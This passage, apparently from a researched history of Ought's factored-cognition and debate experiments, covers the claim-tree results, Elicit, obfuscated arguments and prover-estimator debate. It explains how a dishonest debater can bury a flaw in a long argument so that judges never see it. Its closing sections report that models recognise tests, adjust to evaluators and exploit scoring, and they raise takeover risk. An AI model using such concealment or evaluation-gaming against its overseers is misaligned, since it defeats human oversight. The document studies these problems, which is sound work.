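The choice of claims limits the results further. The staff member who wrote a claim also built its tree, and had instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. The claims needed only a short inference from the text, so even clear success would have provided little evidence about harder ones. Many participants also judged several steps of the same tree and might have learned about the rest of the argument. Ought tried to prevent this through scheduling and discarded judgments from participants who reported it.

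### The cost of the weakest-step rule

When the weakest step decides the verdict, judges can reject a false claim by catching one bad step, but a true claim has to pass every judgment. If judges accept each sound step 90 per cent of the time, independently, an argument with five sound steps passes about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). With the 25th percentile and the 50 per cent threshold, judges rejected 12 of the 24 true claims, about what one would expect if each step had an 85 per cent chance of passing. Ought found that mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections, so some of the rejected steps were flawed.

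The problem grows quickly with depth. Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would reliably settle a larger set of claims than trees of depth 2. A depth-5 tree has 121 steps if each claim has three subclaims, except in the last layer, where claims rest on quotations. Even if judges accepted 99 per cent of sound steps, a true claim would survive only about 30 per cent of the time. Improving on this would take much more accurate judges, much simpler steps, or a rule that lets strong evidence in one branch make up for doubt in another.

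### The high-school activists

With the same settings, Ought reported that judges accepted nine false claims, although its precision and accuracy figures imply eight. One was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The tree supported this claim with two quotations, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these phrases could reasonably think the activists were teenagers.

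The phrases come from Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's 2013 review of *The East*, a film about an anarchist group that takes revenge on corporations. He complains that the film falls back on a cliché about activists, and he uses "kids" and "brats" to describe immature adults. He also describes one member as a "Stanford-trained former aid worker". The second expert could have quoted that phrase, but a judge might still have taken the aid worker for the one adult among teenagers. The rest of the evidence is spread across the review, and quotations were limited to 200 characters.

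In the general pattern Ought described, a false claim S looks likely given only a short quotation q, with P(S | q) above 0.6, but unlikely given the whole text t as well, with P(S | q, t) below 0.1. Sometimes a 300-character quotation would have been enough to correct the impression, but sometimes the relevant context was spread across a review of about 5,000 characters.

A bigger tree could help here if the second expert could make claims as well as quote. The expert could claim that the activists are adults and support this with several passages, which other judges would then check one at a time. Ought proposed this change to address missing evidence, a factor in eight of the false acceptances. In one of those trees, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer was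 excited about the film spreading and that the film was political, but not that its politics were why the reviewer was excited. In fact, the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the second expert could not have shown it with a quotation because the fault was in the reasoning.

Ought also thought that eight of the false acceptances involved steps that were too complex, which larger trees could split into simpler ones. But under the weakest-step rule, splitting a step can also make judges more likely to reject a true claim. If judges accept a sound step 90 per cent of the time, replacing it with three smaller ones helps true claims only if judges accept each of the three more than about 96.5 per cent of the time.

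Larger trees might also help judges accept some of the true claims they rejected. In six of the 12 rejections, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotations cannot convey the effect. More layers would leave room to argue from several scenes, although someone would still have to put the overall impression into words. More layers would not help with claims that were themselves ambiguous, which contributed to five of the rejections. Those claims needed checking before anyone built a tree. Ought stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 without testing any of these remedies.

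## From human participants to language models

Ought always intended to have machine-learning systems eventually do its participants' work. It first tried this in 2019, while the factored evaluation games were still running, with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released that year. William Saunders led the effort. Ought wanted to keep its experiments with people close to what would be needed for machine learning, and to estimate when models could take over.

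The first trial used Complex Web Questions, a collection of questions that take more than one look-up. Answering one of them requires finding out which actress played Martha Alston, then what role she has in *Finding Nemo*. GPT-2 broke each question into subquestions, Google supplied answers to them, and the system combined the results. Ought reported that the system answered about 30 per cent of the questions correctly. Ought gave no figure for the same questions without decomposition, so the result doesn't show whether splitting them helped.

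In the second trial, GPT-2 learned to break down estimation problems, such as the number of cells in a certain tiny frog. A person might divide the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15 per cent of the time on problems held back from training. Matching is a harsh test, since there are often several sensible ways to split a problem, but Ought had to write its examples in a rigid format to get even this result. Ought called the two results "initial (weak) evidence" that training language models on decompositions might be promising. Both trials tested factored generation, so no model had to judge between an honest answer and a malicious one.

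### The turn to Elicit

After the claim-tree report of January 2020, Ought published no more results from human participants. Wei Dai, who found that report inconclusive, later asked whether it was the last. Dai wrote, "Does anyone know the story of what happened", and asked what it implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition, but nobody replied.

In Ought's August 2022 *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, someone asked why it was building a product instead of working directly on alignment. Ought recalled that choosing a task for the early experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. It could have used essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, Ought could not tell whether the mechanism did not work or whether a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. The findings "seemed brittle", depended heavily on assumptions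 about the task, and looked unlikely to hold up in real use.

That judgment concerns the experiments more than factored cognition. It fits the claim-tree results, which depended heavily on the chosen settings. It also means a success would have been hard to interpret, because judges who did well on film reviews might have done badly on anything else.

Ought built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise scientific papers, and described it as an implementation of factored cognition. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, a system could ask whether the participants knew which group they were in, and whether the researchers did. To answer the first question, it could ask whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs discuss placebos, and finally whether a particular paragraph mentions one. That last question is much like those at the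 lowest level of Ought's reading games, and a small model can answer it and point to the relevant words.

In 2021 a reader complained that Ought won early support for testing Christiano's ideas and then moved to a product, Elicit, that seemed to have little to do with alignment. An Ought co-founder replied that Elicit was "the natural continuation" of the work with human participants. Developers can train a system end to end, adjusting all of it to produce outputs that score well, or build it from subtasks that people understand. The co-founder thought the second approach might be safer if it could stay competitive with the first, and Elicit was a bet that it could.

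The reply is fair about decomposition. But by Ought's definitions, finding papers, answering questions from their abstracts and summarising the answers is factored generation, which Ought had set aside in March 2019. The work also no longer involved a malicious expert, so it didn't address the main question in Christiano's post, which was whether a judge can reward good work from someone who would rather cheat.

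Ought had a safety argument for Elicit, but a questioner in the 2022 session objected that the small models might themselves be misaligned. Ought answered that smaller models are less able to hide a scheme and that narrow tasks make it easier to collect good feedback. It expected to reduce end-to-end training but not avoid it altogether. It also admitted that models were "barely capable enough" to stand in for crowd workers, which limited what it could learn from them, and that using a larger model was sometimes the best way to fix a problem in the product. If that were generally true, developers would have little commercial reason to decompose tasks.

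Ought (2023) announced in September that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, sold it Ought's intellectual property and transferred most of the staff. Ought kept a stake in the new company, which had raised $9 million. An independent board decided to sell. Its members were Christiano, Owen Cotton-Barratt, and Owain Evans, who had co-written the account of the relay. They expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, though it might become active again if Elicit made money.

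Elicit is still in business. In 2022, about 45,000 people had tried it. According to Elicit's *AI for research & decision-making*, more than five million researchers now rely on it. In September 2026, its product manager described a feature that repeats a piece of research every day or week and reports what has changed (Annamalai, 2026, *Introducing Routines*).

### Christiano's return to theory

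John Wentworth remembered asking Christiano in the summer of 2019 what he would do when Ought's experiments failed. Wentworth wrote three years later that Christiano basically said "back to more foundational research".

By the spring of 2021, Christiano had left OpenAI and was setting up the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit devoted at first to theory. In *AMA*, a long question-and-answer thread from that spring, he said he had left largely because he wanted to work on conceptual problems. He did not present the move as a verdict on the experiments. He said he had always expected to return to conceptual work, and would have done so sooner if Geoffrey Irving's departure had not left him managing OpenAI's alignment team.

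When asked which work made him most proud, Christiano named making it more practical to train models from human feedback, and a line of theory that ran through iterated amplification to "a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" and then to his new project. He did not say that Ought's participants had helped to find those limits, and he did not discuss their results anywhere in the thread.

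Christiano discussed Elicit as a funder and board member. He called it a step towards tools for open-ended tasks that need something "more like 'wisdom'", and thought it would become a good test of applying machine learning where no ready-made data exist. For him, the main question was whether the team could build an excellent product.

### False arguments with hidden flaws

The limit Christiano described most fully came from a different set of experiments with people. In 2020 he and Elizabeth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, tested debate on physics problems, using software that Saunders built. The debaters knew physics. The judges had to pass a test of careful reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so they would be attentive but unable to solve the problems themselves.

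Barnes and Christiano fixed several weaknesses in the rules. To stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions, for instance, they required both sides to state their claims explicitly and settle them one at a time. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, where a dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false answer and an equally able opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it.

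They illustrated this with a number too large for anyone to factor. A standard test proves that the number has smaller factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater picks a value X and argues that the number has no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but may not know which.

A second example shows how far a debater can take this. Suppose F is false, and A is some statement that both debaters think has an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater defends F with two claims:

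1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second is true only because its condition is never met. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement, giving four claims of which exactly one is false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, claims, only one of them false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of picking the false one.

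Better judges do not solve this, because factored evaluation relies on the honest expert to challenge bad subanswers, and here the honest expert does not know which one to challenge. Even if every judge decides correctly on every claim they see, the false answer can still win because the flawed claim never reaches a judge. The honest expert can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but the malicious expert can say the same about any long, sound argument.

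Ought's Most Interesting Branch game is especially exposed to this problem because it follows only one path down the tree. The claim trees were safer because judges checked every step, but that was practical because the trees were tiny. One reader suggested that both sides in a debate could similarly write out their whole arguments at the start and then quote from each other's. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out, whereas debate and amplification had been attractive because they might handle much longer ones.

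Amplification has an equivalent problem. Barnes explained that a decomposition can contain questions that the model can't answer. Such a decomposition may look like a good one, and telling the two apart may require unpacking the whole tree.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument if it was small enough to check, or robust enough to fail only if it had many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them. An expert may be rightly 90 per cent sure of something from years of experience but unable to give reasons that a layperson could verify step by step. They wanted ways to trust what a model had learned from data in those cases, and thought that machine-learning experiments or theory would probably teach them more about this than further experiments with people.

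The evidence for this was narrow, coming from a modest number of physics questions and a small group of debaters. Barnes said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, said in 2023 that he didn't understand why so many people had lost confidence over the problem, since there had never been good reason to think these methods would scale indefinitely. By then, Christiano thought obfuscated arguments were a large part of why debate and amplification could not scale without new ideas, but he saw little sign that they mattered in practice for systems only modestly better than humans.

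In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a theoretical answer called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability, so it no longer has to name the false one. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the game continues from there. A prover who has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it will also struggle to say which estimate is wrong.

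They proved that an honest player can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent if the honest argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not change the conclusion. Stable arguments are close to the robust arguments that Barnes and Christiano were already willing to trust. The proof does not establish that important questions usually have stable arguments, and it helps little when a conclusion depends on many delicate steps.

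### Models in the participants' roles

Christiano said in the same 2023 discussion that decomposition had become a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the leading laboratories. His main regret was trying it too early, with GPT-3. Later models were good enough to do the work of Ought's participants, and the results are much clearer for factored generation than for factored evaluation.

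In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system finished without a mistake. Each call to the model proposed a single move, given little more than the current position and the rule to follow. The system counted these proposals as votes and kept collecting them until one move was far enough ahead. Without the voting, a model that erred once in a thousand moves would have made about a thousand errors. Ensembling, or combining several attempts at the same step, had disappointed Ought, but it worked here because the model's mistakes were mostly unrelated to one another.

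Recursive language models, which Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab proposed the same year, leave more of the decomposition to the model. It writes code to search a long text instead of reading it directly, and passes pieces of the text to further copies of itself. With this method, models handled inputs up to about a hundred times longer than they could take in at once, a limit similar to the one Ought's judges had worked under.

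These results answer part of Wentworth's scepticism, since copies of a model can divide some kinds of work very well. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the division into steps and the rule for each step, and no copy in either system had a reason to deceive the others. The results are therefore evidence that decomposition can make models more capable, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it can expose a dishonest expert.

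The evidence on dishonesty comes mainly from debate experiments. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman summarised two that closely resemble Ought's first game. Each question had two possible answers and was about a story that takes tens of minutes to read. The debaters had the whole story, but the judge saw only the short excerpts the debaters quoted.

In the first experiment people filled every role, and many of the debaters came from New York University's student debating team. Judges picked the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did significantly better than judges who heard from one adviser, and the exchanges were about a third shorter. Ought never obtained evidence nearly this strong that opposition between experts helps a judge who can't read the source.

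The second experiment used Claude 2, an AI model from Anthropic, in every role. Each debater made one long argument. The researchers trained the judge on correct answers and trained the debaters to persuade it. The debaters became more persuasive, even when arguing for the wrong answer, but the judge's accuracy still rose from 73 to 78 per cent. This is some evidence against the worry that practice would favour dishonest debaters, although a gain of five percentage points with one early model leaves it uncertain what would happen with much stronger debaters.

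Neither experiment tested factored evaluation, because one judge saw the entire debate and nobody had to judge part of it without knowing the rest. The stories also share a weakness with Ought's film reviews, since a quotation can often settle the question. Bowman wanted to move to graduate-level science questions that depend on know-how experts seldom write down, but thought full trials would have to wait for better models. He ended by asking what to do if even the simplest argument for an answer is too complex for any judge, a question Barnes and Christiano had also faced.

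### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by saying that he saw a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he said in a later lecture that models can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants. In its experiments with human participants, Ought had to instruct a participant to mislead the judge.

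In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later that month, Christiano still argued that better graders and fixes for models that exploit their scoring would help for the next few generations of models. But according to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out the rest themselves.

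Christiano's explanation of the danger has changed little since he wrote about Ought. In Toronto, he warned that training rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the difference (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).
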